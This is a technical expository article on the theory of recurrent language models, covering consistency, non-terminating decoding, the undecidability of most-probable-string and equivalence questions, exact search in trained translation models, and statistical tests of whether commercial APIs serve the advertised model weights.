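If a model has finitely many possible hidden states and uses softmax, the probabilities of its finite strings always sum to one, because softmax makes the end-marker probability positive in every state and the smallest of these finitely many values is a lower bound. In finite-state models that allow probabilities of zero, the sum can be less than one. In an example from Du and colleagues, at the start and after each *a*, the model writes *a* with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1, and writes *b* with probability 0.2. After a *b*, it can only write more *b*'s. The finite strings it can produce therefore contain no *b*, and their total probability is 0.1 · (1 + 0.7 + 0.7² + …) = 0.1/0.3 = 1/3.

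Such a model is consistent exactly when every state reachable from the start has some path to an ending. A computer can check this by following the arrows in the model's diagram. It can also calculate the total by removing all states that are unreachable or have no path to an ending, then computing s(I − P)⁻¹t. Here P is the matrix of probabilities of moving between the remaining states, s is the vector of their starting probabilities, t is the vector of their stopping probabilities, and I is the identity matrix. In the example, P is the single number 0.7, and the formula gives 1/3 again.

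Agarwal and Thakkar (2025), in *Stochastic Languages at Sub-stochastic Cost*, study a more general device, the cost register automaton, which is a finite-state machine with a few registers that hold real numbers. The machine updates its registers with each letter it reads, and at the end of the string an output function computes the string's weight from their contents. The machine does not use next-token probabilities, so the weights of all strings may add up to any total, including infinity.

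In general, no algorithm can decide whether the total is finite. Agarwal and Thakkar reduce the Post correspondence problem to this question. The problem is to decide, given a list of word pairs, whether there is a nonempty sequence of pairs, with repetition allowed, in which the first words joined together spell the same text as the second words. Emil Post showed that this is undecidable. The automaton reads a sequence of pairs, stores the two texts as decimal numbers in its registers, and outputs 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The empty sequence always gets a 1. If a nonempty solution exists, repeating it gives infinitely many more, so the total is infinite. Otherwise, the total is exactly 1.

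The updates in this proof are linear, and the undecidability comes from the equality test in the output. If the output function is also linear, apart from added constants, and no number is negative, the total can be computed in polynomial time. The automaton is then equivalent to a finite-state machine with weighted transitions. If M is the sum of the transition matrices for all letters, the total involves the series I + M + M² + …. This series converges exactly when every eigenvalue of M has absolute value below 1, and its sum is then (I − M)⁻¹. The published proof wrongly assumes that, once the useless states are removed, every state can be reached from every other. A chain of two states is a counterexample. The theorem still holds, because the same argument applies separately to each group of states that can all reach one another.

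In one of Agarwal and Thakkar's examples, the weights leaving one state add up to 7/6, yet the total over all strings is 1. In the leaking language model, by contrast, every local sum is 1 but the total is smaller. Agarwal and Thakkar show that an automaton with non-negative weights and a total of 1 can always be rescaled, without changing any string's weight, so that no state's outgoing weights add up to more than 1. The ReLU language model is not in this class because neither ReLU nor softmax is linear.

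### Output that does not stop in practice

A consistent model can still produce endless text if the decoding method doesn't sample from the model's own distribution. Suppose a model has only one letter, *a*, and at every step gives it probability 0.6 and the end marker 0.4. Ordinary sampling stops after 2.5 predictions on average. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it always produces an endless string of *a*'s, which has probability 0 under the model. Welleck and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any decoding method that leaves out the less probable tokens at each step, including beam search and the common top-k and nucleus sampling.

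They also measured how often decoding fails to stop. They trained two kinds of bounded recurrent network on Wikipedia text, gave them ten-token prompts and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training sequence. Under greedy decoding, 12.35% of continuations from a tanh network reached that length, as did 1.53% from an LSTM, a network with gates that control what it remembers. Ordinary sampling always stopped before the limit. For GPT-2, a transformer that they fine-tuned on similar text, 37.91% of greedy continuations reached a lower limit of 500 tokens. All of these models assign probabilities that sum to one, so the failures came from the decoding method.

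One of their remedies is to keep the end marker among the candidates at every step of top-k or nucleus sampling. Another changes the model so that the end marker's probability rises at every step and is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^t at the t-th prediction, for a small chosen number ε. This probability exceeds 1/2 within about 0.7/ε steps, at which point greedy decoding has to stop. With ε = 0.0025, the modified GPT-2 always stopped within 500 tokens, but its perplexity rose from 20.92 to 27.25, meaning it predicted the text noticeably less well.

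The problem returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. It counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model it was trained to imitate, looped in 4%. At low temperature, the rate was 76% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% for one with 32 billion. Loops were more common on harder problems, with OpenThinker3-1.5B looping on 51% of the hardest and 13% of the easiest.

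Temperature is a number by which the sampling program divides all scores before applying softmax. If a model's scores are bounded, the end marker's probability at temperature τ is at least 1/(1 + K · e^(B/τ)). This lower bound is positive at every temperature above zero, so the text still ends with probability one, but the bound shrinks extremely fast as τ approaches 0. Greedy decoding is the limiting case and has no positive lower bound. In the experiments of Pipis and colleagues, looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, though the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than the model they imitated.

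Pipis and colleagues attribute the loops to errors in learning. Suppose the model can't distinguish the right next step from n − 1 alternatives, while repeating an earlier remark is easy and occurs in the training data with probability p. If the model fits the data as well as it can, it gives the repetition probability p and each of the n candidates only (1 − p)/n. When n is large, greedy decoding picks the repetition, even if most of the training examples go on to a new step. The model then faces much the same choice again, and each repetition makes the next one more likely.

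*Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that during such loops, the hidden states of two open models, with 14 and 8 billion parameters, settle into a repeating cycle. It also reports that the models' reasoning becomes circular before the text repeats. A program that monitors the hidden states might therefore be able to interrupt a loop before it appears in the output.

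## Can we find the most probable string, or show that none exceeds a threshold?

Finding a model's most probable string and showing that no string has a probability above some threshold c both require searching infinitely many strings. If a string above c exists, the search eventually finds it, but it is difficult to know when to stop if none has been found.

### Why no algorithm can decide the question

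Chen and colleagues prove that the question is undecidable with the same one-letter network that they use for consistency. It simulates a Turing machine M. Let pₜ be the probability of the end marker, EOS, after t letters. If M never halts, then at every step

pₜ = 1/(1 + e^(2(t+1))).

If M halts after T steps, this formula holds only up to t = T, and from then on

pₜ = 1/(1 + e^(3T+5−t)).

Suppose M never halts. To produce a^n, the model has to predict EOS after n letters, so the probability of a^n is at most pₙ. The largest pₙ is p₀ = 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.119, so no string has a probability above 0.12.

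Now suppose M halts after T steps, and consider the string a^(3T+5). Over the first T + 1 steps, the model gives a the probabilities 1/(1 + e^-2), 1/(1 + e^-4) and so on. Their product is above 0.86 for every T. Over the next 2T + 4 steps, the probability of a falls from 1/(1 + e^-(2T+4)) to 1/(1 + e^-1), and the product of these probabilities is above 0.59 for every T. EOS then has probability 1/2. The string's probability is therefore more than 0.86 · 0.59 · 0.5, which is above 0.25.

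So the network has a string above 0.12 exactly when M halts, and an algorithm for the best-string question would solve the halting problem.

For a machine that halts after two steps, the numbers are:

| Letters n | Probability that the output begins with a^n | Probability that EOS comes next | R(a^n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
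| 3 | 0.863 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 9 | 0.799 | 0.119 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.704 | 0.269 | 0.189 |
| 11 | 0.514 | 0.5 | 0.257 |
| 12 | 0.257 | 0.731 | 0.188 |
| 13 | 0.069 | 0.881 | 0.061 |

For T = 2, the most probable string is a^11, with a probability of about 0.257. Chen and colleagues give the length of the most probable string as 3T − 5, which for T = 2 would be the string a, with a probability of only 0.016. By their own formula, EOS reaches probability 1/2 after 3T + 5 letters, so the length should be 3T + 5, though the error doesn't affect the theorem.

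The result also holds for thresholds other than 0.12. If we multiply both scores by 10 and then add 5 to the score of EOS, every string has a probability below one in a million when M never halts, and a^(3T+5) has a probability above 0.98 when M halts. So no algorithm can even distinguish models whose strings are all extremely improbable from models that almost always write the same string. Larger multipliers give the same result for any fixed threshold between 0 and 1.

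Marzouk and de la Higuera draw a corollary that matters for forbidden outputs. Given a set of strings described by a finite-state machine, it is also undecidable whether the model gives any string in the set a probability above c, because the set may contain every string.

### When a search can stop

If the model is consistent, the question becomes decidable. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues goes through all strings in some order, computes their probabilities, and keeps a running total. It returns "yes" if a string has a probability above c. Otherwise, it returns "no" once the total passes 1 − c, because the remaining strings then share less than c between them. One of these must happen because the probabilities of a consistent model sum to one.

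In the example with T = 2, take c = 0.3. The probabilities of the twelve strings from the empty string to a^11 add up to 0.743. The remaining strings have a combined probability of at most 0.257, which is less than c, so the answer is "no". If M never halts, the answer for c = 0.3 is also "no", but the total never exceeds 0.14 and the algorithm runs forever.

The same method finds the most probable string if the threshold is the highest probability found so far. The search stops when the total probability of the unexamined strings is below that threshold. Softmax gives every string a positive probability, so this eventually happens.

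Marzouk and de la Higuera use the same enumeration for consistent models with any computable activation function, not only ReLU. According to *On the Computation of Distances for Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars* (2014), the most probable string of a probabilistic context-free grammar is also computable, although several other questions about these grammars are undecidable.

### Searching prefixes

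Checking every string is wasteful because most have a prefix that already rules them out. Let P(u) be the probability that the model's output begins with the string u. It is the product of the next-token probabilities along u, without the final EOS. Every string that begins with u has probability at most P(u), so if P(u) is c or less, we can discard u and all its continuations.

This gives a search that proceeds one length at a time:

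1. Start with the empty prefix, which has P = 1.
2. For each surviving prefix u, compute R(u) by multiplying P(u) by the probability of EOS after u. If R(u) > c, answer "yes".
3. Extend every surviving prefix by each possible token, and keep the extensions with P above c.
4. If none survive, answer "no". Otherwise return to step 2.

Fewer than 1/c prefixes of any given length can survive. Each survivor has a probability above c, and the probabilities of all prefixes of that length add up to at most 1 because an output can begin with only one of them. With c = 0.01, the search never holds more than 99 prefixes of the same length, regardless of vocabulary size. *Computing the Most Probable String with a Probabilistic Finite State Machine* (de la Higuera and Oncina, 2013) uses this bound in a search algorithm for finite-state models.

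For a consistent model, the search must also end. If it never ended, there would be surviving prefixes of every length. Because the vocabulary is finite, at least one first token must begin surviving prefixes of every length. After that token, the same holds for at least one second token, and so on. These tokens form an infinite string whose prefixes all have probabilities above c. The model would then generate this string with probability at least c, but a consistent model generates infinite strings with probability 0.

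If a machine M never halts, the network that simulates it has such an endless branch. P(a^n) falls from 1 to 0.881 and 0.865, then levels off at about 0.862. For any threshold between 0.12 and 0.86, the search keeps one prefix at every length and never stops. If M instead halts after a million steps, the search computes the same probabilities for the first million letters.

The prefix search still stops on some inconsistent models. If the network has a second letter, b, with the same score as a at every step, the end marker is even less likely, so most of the probability still goes to endless strings. But each letter has a probability below 1/2, so a prefix of length 4 has a probability below 2^-4, which is less than 0.1. For c = 0.1, the prefix search therefore stops by length 4. The enumeration of whole strings would never stop if M didn't halt, because no string has a probability above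 0.1 and the total stays near 0.07, far below the 0.9 needed to answer "no". The prefix search fails to stop only if some *single* endless string has a probability of at least c.

### A promise that no algorithm can check

Consistency guarantees that both searches stop, but if they stop on an inconsistent model, the answer is still correct. An auditor can therefore run the prefix search on any recurrent language model and trust any result it returns. While the search is still running, though, the auditor can't tell whether running it longer would help.

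We can't, in general, check first that the model is consistent, because consistency is undecidable. Cotterell and colleagues give a similar proof for networks without softmax, where the model ends its string when the simulated machine halts. The weaker condition that the prefix search needs can't be checked in general either, because in the one-letter family, whether M halts determines whether the model is consistent or gives a single endless string a probability of 0.86.

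A variant of the network shows that no algorithm can always stop and be right about every consistent model, even if we allow it to be wrong about inconsistent ones. In this variant, the simulated program has two ways to halt. If it halts the first way, the network behaves as before and some string has a probability above 0.25. If it halts the second way, the boost that raises the score of EOS grows by 2 per step instead of 3. This exactly cancels the growing gap between the two scores, so the probability of EOS stays fixed at a small positive value. The model is then consistent, but no string has a probability above 0.12.

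Suppose an algorithm A always stops and gives the correct answer for every consistent model. We can then write a program D that takes the text of a program P, builds the network that simulates P running on its own text, and uses A to test whether this network has a string above 0.12. D halts in the first way if A returns "no" and in the second way if A returns "yes". When D runs on its own text, it halts either way, so the network that simulates this run is consistent, and A's answer about it is wrong.

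The promise that a model is consistent has to come from knowing how it was built. For example, bounded activation functions and normalised hidden states each guarantee consistency.

### How long can the best string be?

Even for consistent models, no computable function of a model's size bounds the length of its most probable string. Chen and colleagues prove this with the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state, two-symbol Turing machine that halts when started on a blank tape.

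BB(n) eventually exceeds every computable function. If some computable function g were always at least as large as BB, we could solve the halting problem for these machines by running a machine with n states for g(n) steps. A machine still running after that would never halt.

The n-state machine that runs for BB(n) steps halts, so the network that simulates it is consistent, and the network's most probable string has 3 · BB(n) + 5 letters. The size of the network grows only in proportion to n. If a computable function of a model's size bounded the length of its most probable string, we could compute an upper bound on BB(n) for every n, which is impossible.

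These numbers are enormous even for machines with few states. A collaborative project proved in 2024 that BB(5) is 47,176,870, so a consistent model with roughly two hundred neurons can have a most probable string of more than 140 million letters. One known six-state machine runs for more than 10^10^…^10 steps, a tower of fifteen tens, before it halts. In each case the most probable string still has a probability of about 0.257.

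For finite-state models, by contrast, De la Higuera and Oncina prove that if a string has probability p under a generative automaton with n states, it has at most (n + 1)²/p letters. With 200 states and a probability of 0.25, the limit is 161,604 letters. A long path through a few states must visit some state many times, and cutting out the loop between the first visit and any later one gives a shorter path that is at least as probable. If the string were too long, there would be so many of these shorter paths that their probabilities would add up to more than 1. The argument fails for recurrent models with exact numbers, because the hidden state need never return to an earlier value.

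### A limit on depth from the end marker

A lower bound on the probability of the end marker gives a computable limit for recurrent models too. Suppose EOS has a probability of at least d after every prefix. A prefix of length n then has a probability of at most (1 − d)^n. Since 1 − d ≤ e^-d, this is at most e^-dn, which is c or less as soon as n reaches

ln(1/c)/d.

The search discards every prefix of that length. For c = 0.01 and d = 0.01, this length is about 460 tokens. Fewer than 100 prefixes remain at each length, so the search takes fewer than 46,000 evaluations of the model.

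The amount of work depends on c and d but hardly on what the network computes. A network with clipped neurons may be simulating a Turing machine whose running time nobody can predict. But its scores are bounded, so there is a floor d, and the probability of every prefix falls below the threshold long before an extremely slow machine halts.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the floor calculated earlier is about 4 · 10^-14, so in the worst case the search for c = 0.01 might have to go about 10^14 tokens deep. The search computes the model's actual probabilities as it goes and stops sooner if they shrink faster than the floor requires.

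When the threshold c is very small, 1/c no longer usefully limits the number of prefixes. If c may shrink exponentially with the length of the string, the search can take exponentially long, and *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows that finding the best string is then NP-hard.

### Exact search in trained models

Trained models turned out to be much easier to search than the worst case suggests. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) searched translation models for the most probable translation of a given source sentence. They ran beam search, which extends a fixed number of promising prefixes in parallel, and used the probability of its result as the threshold. Then they explored the prefixes depth first, discarding any whose probability fell below the threshold and raising the threshold whenever they found a more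 probable translation. At each prefix they tried the end marker first, because finding a probable complete translation early lets the search discard more prefixes.

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) gives an example of how much this helps. Once the search has found a complete translation with a probability of 1/5000, it can ignore every less probable prefix. By the counting argument above, fewer than 5,000 prefixes of each length remain, although a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token prefixes.

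Stahlberg and Byrne applied exact search to a transformer translating 2,169 English sentences into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100, while beam search with ten prefixes scored 30.3. Beam search did better because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. With 100 prefixes, it still missed it for 53.6%.

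Other architectures had the same problem. The most probable translation was empty for 47.7% of the sentences with a recurrent LSTM model and 25.8% with a larger transformer. It was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens. Ruling out very short translations didn't help much, since the most probable of the remaining ones were still too short. But when the search considered only translations of the same length as the human one, the results were slightly better than those of beam search.

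Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, measured how many model evaluations exact search needs to find the most probable string and prove that it is the most probable. In their translation tests, about half of the sentences needed no more than 1,000 evaluations. Some needed 100,000 or more, but all needed fewer than a million.

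They also trained a transformer to correct grammatical errors, a task with far fewer acceptable answers than translation. On this task, 1,000 evaluations were enough for nearly every sentence, and beam search with more than ten prefixes always found the most probable string. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (2021), Forster, Meister and Cotterell studied an even narrower task, producing the inflected forms of words. The empty string was almost never the most probable, and greedy search often found the string that was.

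Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfectly trained model can have a useless most probable string, whereas Stahlberg and Byrne treated the empty translations as a serious failure of the model. Suppose there are 2^100 equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, each with a probability of about 8 · 10^-31. If the training data sometimes contain one of ten bad outputs instead, a bad output becomes the most probable string once the overall error rate exceeds about 8 · 10^-30. At that rate, someone sampling from the model would almost never see a bad output. With only 20 good abstracts, the error rate would have to exceed one third.

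Their measurements fit this explanation. In a Chinese-English translation model, the empty string became less probable as the source sentence got longer, yet it was more often the most probable output. The probability of each good translation must have fallen even faster, as we would expect if longer sentences have many more possible translations.

Yoshida and colleagues also searched three versions of the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA for the most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions. That response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions with the original model, but for only 16% and 7.7% with two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuning data always contained full responses, which probably explains the difference. When the original model's most probable response wasn't empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer. The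 most probable response could also be useless in other ways, such as repeating the prompt. In their translation and story models, the most probable string of a given length was nearly always fluent if that length was long enough, but searching beyond 12 tokens took too much computation.

### What a bound on single strings misses

The most probable string is a poor guide to what a model usually generates. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which each step produces A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise. Over 100 steps, the most probable sequence is all A's, but its probability is only about 2 · 10^-10, and a typical sequence contains about 20 B's.

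This limits the value of a proof that no forbidden string has a probability above c. An auditor needs such a proof when the harm lies in one exact string, such as a password or a private key. But suppose a model always answers with dangerous instructions and spreads its probability evenly over 2^100 wordings. No single string then has a probability above 10^-30, so the model passes the test at any practical threshold. To rule out such a model, the auditor has to bound the total probability of all forbidden strings. A prefix search can do that for a given prompt if it adds up the probabilities of the forbidden strings it finds and tracks the probability still unexplored, as *BEAVER* (2025) does for current language models.

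## Can we tell whether two models define the same distribution?

An audit covers one model, but people often use a copy of it. Someone may have compressed the copy to fit a smaller device, or a company may run it behind an API, which lets customers send prompts without access to the model. If the copy gives every string the same probability as the original, everything the audit established about the original's probabilities also holds for the copy. But Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that even two programs running the same weights can produce noticeably different distributions, because they group requests or round numbers differently.

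Researchers who extract a finite-state machine from a network face the same question. In some methods, they propose a machine, check whether it matches the network, and use any string on which the two differ to improve the machine. No exact check can work for all recurrent language models. Marzouk and de la Higuera report that Weiss and colleagues, who developed one of these methods, check by sampling from both models, which guarantees only an approximate match.

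### A difference at a single step

Chen and colleagues prove this with the one-letter network whose halting signal is 1 only at the step T when a Turing machine M halts. They give the letter a a score of 0 at every step and use the halting signal as the score of the end marker, EOS. They compare this network with the simplest model from the beginning, which gives a and EOS probability 1/2 each at every step, so that R(a^n) = 2^-(n+1).

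If M never halts, both scores in the network are always 0, and the two models define the same distribution. If M halts after T steps, EOS has probability e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.731 after exactly T letters and 1/2 after any other number of letters. The string a^T then has probability 0.731 · 2^-T in the network but 0.5 · 2^-T in the simple model. So the distributions are the same exactly when M never halts, and an algorithm that could decide whether two models define the same distribution would solve the halting problem.

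The simple model is the same for every M, so the question is undecidable even when one of the two models is fixed and trivial. Marzouk and de la Higuera replace the simple model with a one-state automaton that writes a or stops, each with probability 1/2. In their network, the halting signal raises the score of a instead of EOS, which increases the probability of a from 1/2 to 2/3 under their base-2 softmax. So no algorithm can always check a proposed explanation of a network, even when that explanation is a one-state machine.

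If two models define different distributions, we can confirm it by checking strings one by one until we find one to which they assign different probabilities. But no computable function of the models' sizes bounds the length of that string, so if we haven't found a difference, we can't tell when we've checked enough strings to conclude that the distributions are the same.

The same network shows that no algorithm can always find a model's smallest exact equivalent. Chen and colleagues ask whether a given network has an exact equivalent with at most k neurons, a question that matters for running large models on phones. A network with no neurons has no memory, so it predicts the same probabilities at every step. The halting network has an equivalent of this kind exactly when M never halts, so the question is undecidable even for k = 0. Engineers can still shrink a model by distillation, which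 trains a small network to imitate a large one, but the two are not guaranteed to match exactly.

### Consistency is not enough, but a tolerance helps

Both models in the proof are consistent, because EOS has a probability of at least 1/2 at every step. Consistency makes the threshold question decidable, but it doesn't help decide exact equality, where even the smallest difference in probability matters. If the two models match on all strings of up to a thousand letters, the longer strings have a total probability of at most 2^-1001 in each model, but their individual probabilities may still differ between the models.

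When M halts, the network moves only 0.231 · 2^-T of the total probability from longer strings to a^T. That is about 0.0002 for T = 10 and 2 · 10^-31 for T = 100. Differences this small would rarely matter, so we could instead ask whether the models agree to within a tolerance.

Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that it is decidable whether a consistent network and a consistent probabilistic automaton assign some string probabilities that differ by more than a given tolerance c. The algorithm enumerates strings as in the threshold question and keeps a running total of the probabilities under each model. It returns "yes" if it finds a string whose two probabilities differ by more than c. Once both totals exceed 1 − c, every remaining string has a probability below c in both models, so the algorithm returns "no". For the halting network and the simple model, ten strings are enough for c = 0.001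 and twenty for c = 0.000001, however long M runs.

The argument works for any two consistent models whose probabilities we can compute, and the prefix search makes it faster. The two models' probabilities for a string can differ by more than c only if at least one of them is above c, and the prefix search lists all such strings.

However, the largest difference on a single string can be a poor measure of how much two models differ. Suppose two models each spread their probability evenly over 2^100 strings, with no string in common. No string's probability differs by more than 10^-30, yet the models never produce the same output. A better measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over all strings. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any *set* of strings. If an audit shows that a model produces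 forbidden outputs with a probability of at most 0.01, then any copy within a total variation distance of 0.001 produces them with a probability of at most 0.011.

For consistent models, an algorithm can compute this distance to any accuracy ε by enumerating strings until their total probability under each model exceeds 1 − ε. The remaining strings add at most ε to the distance. Marzouk and de la Higuera state as a corollary that no algorithm can compute any distance between a network and an automaton, because a distance is zero exactly when the two are equal. For consistent models, this rules out exact computation but not approximation.

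If the models need not be consistent, no algorithm can even approximate the difference between their distributions. We can compare the network that Chen and colleagues use for the threshold question with a copy whose halting signal we fix at 0. If M never halts, the two define the same distribution. If M halts after T steps, the string a^(3T+5) has a probability above 0.25 in the network and almost 0 in the copy. An algorithm that could estimate the difference to within 0.1 would therefore let us decide whether M halts.

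Two models separated by a small distance can also have different next-token probabilities on some prompts. If M halts after 100 steps, the halting network is within 10^-30 of the simple model. But given the prompt a^100, the network stops immediately with probability 0.731 instead of 0.5. The distance is tiny only because the models almost never generate a hundred letters on their own. It is undecidable, even for consistent models, whether any prompt makes the next-token probabilities differ by more than 0.2, because in this family such a prompt exists exactly when M halts.

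### Why weighted automata are easier to compare

For weighted automata with rational weights, exact equality is decidable in polynomial time. A weighted automaton with n states has a row vector α of starting weights, a column vector η of final weights and an n × n matrix M(a) for each letter a. The weight of a string a₁…aₖ is

α · M(a₁) · … · M(aₖ) · η.

Automata that generate strings at random are a special case. Kiefer (2020), in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, gives an algorithm for two automata with n₁ and n₂ states:

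1. Combine them into one automaton with n₁ + n₂ states by placing their matrices in separate blocks and reversing the sign of the second automaton's starting weights. The weight of each string is now the difference between its two original weights.
2. Start a list of vectors with the combined starting vector α.
3. Multiply each vector on the list by each letter's matrix. Add the result to the list unless it is a linear combination of vectors already there.
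4. When there is nothing more to add, multiply every vector on the list by η. The automata are equivalent exactly when all the results are zero.

The list can't grow beyond n₁ + n₂ vectors, because a space with that many dimensions has no larger set of independent vectors. The vector that the automaton reaches on any string is a linear combination of vectors on the list. If η gives zero for each vector on the list, it gives zero for every combination of them, and so for every string.

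For example, we can compare the one-state automaton above with a two-state automaton that switches states after each a but also continues or stops with probability 1/2 each. The combined starting vector is (1, −1, 0). After one a it becomes (1/2, 0, −1/2), and after two it becomes (1/4, −1/4, 0), which is a quarter of the starting vector and so isn't added to the list. All three final weights are 1/2, so both vectors on the list give zero. Checking the empty string and the string a therefore proves that the automata agree on every string.

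If two automata differ, they differ on some string of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 letters. Kiefer traces the method to a 1961 paper by Marcel-Paul Schützenberger and notes that textbooks from the 1970s still described an exponential-time algorithm based on this length limit. Wen-Guey Tzeng published an explicit polynomial-time algorithm in 1992. *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2013) gives a randomised procedure, suited to parallel computers, that either reports that the automata are equivalent or returns a string on which they differ. Finding the smallest equivalent weighted automaton also takes polynomial time.

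The method fails for ReLU networks because their updates are not linear. When a hidden state is a linear combination of earlier states, the next state need not be the same combination of their successors. The halting signal can therefore stay at 0 for a million steps and then become 1, even in a network with a few hundred neurons.

Chen and colleagues write that equivalence is undecidable for nondeterministic weighted automata, in which a letter can lead from one state to several others. This is wrong when the weights are rational numbers. Kiefer's algorithm covers nondeterministic automata, since a row of a letter's matrix may have any number of nonzero entries. Chen and colleagues cite a 1968 paper by T. V. Griffiths about "generalized machines", which read one string and write another. Griffiths proved that no algorithm can decide whether two nondeterministic machines of this kind allow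 the same pairs of input and output. Such a machine can count as a weighted automaton if its weights are sets of strings, but Kiefer's algorithm relies on subtraction, and we can't subtract sets of strings as we can numbers.

Some recurrent networks are equivalent to finite-state machines. In *Recurrent Neural Language Models as Probabilistic Finite-state Automata*, Svete and Cotterell (2023) study networks whose neurons output 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise. With D neurons, the hidden state has at most 2^D possible values, and each value can serve as a state of a probabilistic automaton. Equality is therefore decidable for these networks. Softmax makes their transition probabilities irrational, but the algorithm still works with the same kind of exact arithmetic used to compare a single string's probability with a threshold. It takes a lot of computation, however, because a network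 with only 20 neurons can have a million states. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that comparing a network with an automaton is computationally hard even when string length is limited, whether the probabilities must match exactly or only within a tolerance.

### Estimating the distance from samples

Large models have too many possible strings to enumerate, but sampling can estimate the total variation distance. Price and colleagues give a method for outputs of n tokens when the auditor can read both models' next-token probabilities. The auditor samples many outputs from the original and computes each one's probability under both models. An output scores 0 if the copy gives it at least as high a probability as the original does. Otherwise, it scores 1 minus the ratio of the copy's probability to the original's. The average score estimates the distance.

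To see why, write π(s) for the original's probability of s and μ(s) for the copy's. An output with μ(s) < π(s) turns up with probability π(s) and contributes 1 − μ(s)/π(s), so on average it adds π(s) − μ(s). The expected result is the total amount by which the original's probabilities exceed the copy's, which is exactly the total variation distance. Because every recorded number lies between 0 and 1, a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding shows that

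N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples are enough for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 samples, and 0.01 takes 18,445. These numbers don't depend on the vocabulary or on the length of the outputs, though longer outputs take more work to evaluate. The method makes a number of next-token queries proportional to n/ε², and Price and colleagues prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

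In practice, noise can make a model seem to differ from itself. When Price and colleagues sent the same text to a model repeatedly, they got slightly different probabilities, partly because the software processed the text together with different requests. To reduce this noise, they averaged the results of repeated queries when comparing several programs that compute a transformer's attention layers. As they averaged more queries, the estimated distance between two settings that turned out to run the same program shrank until it matched the noise, while the distance between two different programs settled at a positive value.

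Many companies don't reveal next-token probabilities. If the auditor can only request a random next token after any chosen text, the method of Price and colleagues needs on the order of n²K/ε² queries, where K is the largest number of tokens that can come next. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, that is about two billion queries for n = 1,000, K = 20 and ε = 0.1, compared with a hundred thousand when the probabilities are visible.

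An auditor who sees only complete outputs cannot get a general guarantee. A test can need about 2^(n/2) samples just to distinguish a known distribution over strings of n zeros and ones from all distributions far from it. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) extends this kind of test to strings of unlimited length, provided the reference distribution has a finite-state description. The test uses this description to find a length θ such that strings longer than θ have a total probability below ε/3 under the reference. It then compares only the roughly k strings up to that length, which takes roughly √k/ε² + k/log k samples. For two letters and θ = 20, k is about two million and the test needs hundreds of thousands of samples. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the same θ, k is about 10^94.

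The published guarantee for this test is too strong. According to the guarantee, the test accepts every distribution within ε of the reference, measured by the full sum of absolute differences, but the finite test it calls is guaranteed to accept only within ε/3. The paper also gives the distance for rejection as 5ε/3 in one place and ε in another. The argument works with ε/3 for acceptance and 5ε/3 for rejection, provided the test counts all longer strings as one additional outcome. Between those distances, the test may accept or reject.

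### Tests of commercial APIs

Practical tests need far fewer samples because they check for particular kinds of difference. The test in *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) counts how often two completions have the same token in the same position, and checks whether completions from the same source match more often than completions from different sources. It detected compressed and watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%, using 25 prompts, an average of ten completions per prompt from each source, and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much less likely to detect a model that stored its numbers with 16 bits instead of 32.

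They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each serving one of four Llama models, in the summer of 2024. Eleven had different output distributions from the weights Meta had released. One company's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

If two models fail a test of equality, that is good evidence that they differ, but passing doesn't show that they are the same. The test by Gao and colleagues effectively compares how often each token occurs at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens combine. Suppose one model writes aa or bb and another writes ab or ba, each with equal probability. Both models produce a and b equally often at each position, so the test can't distinguish the models with any number of samples, even though they never produce the same string.

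An auditor may also want to accept some differences, because honest companies choose their own sampling temperatures and hidden instructions. A dishonest company might send only a tenth of the requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test designed to tolerate honest variation and still detect partial substitution. The test measures how surprising each response is under the advertised model, finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch, and counts the responses that are still extremely surprising. When the researchers adjusted the test of Gao and colleagues to tolerate the same variation, it never detected a 10% substitution in their main comparisons with 200 requests. The new test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time.

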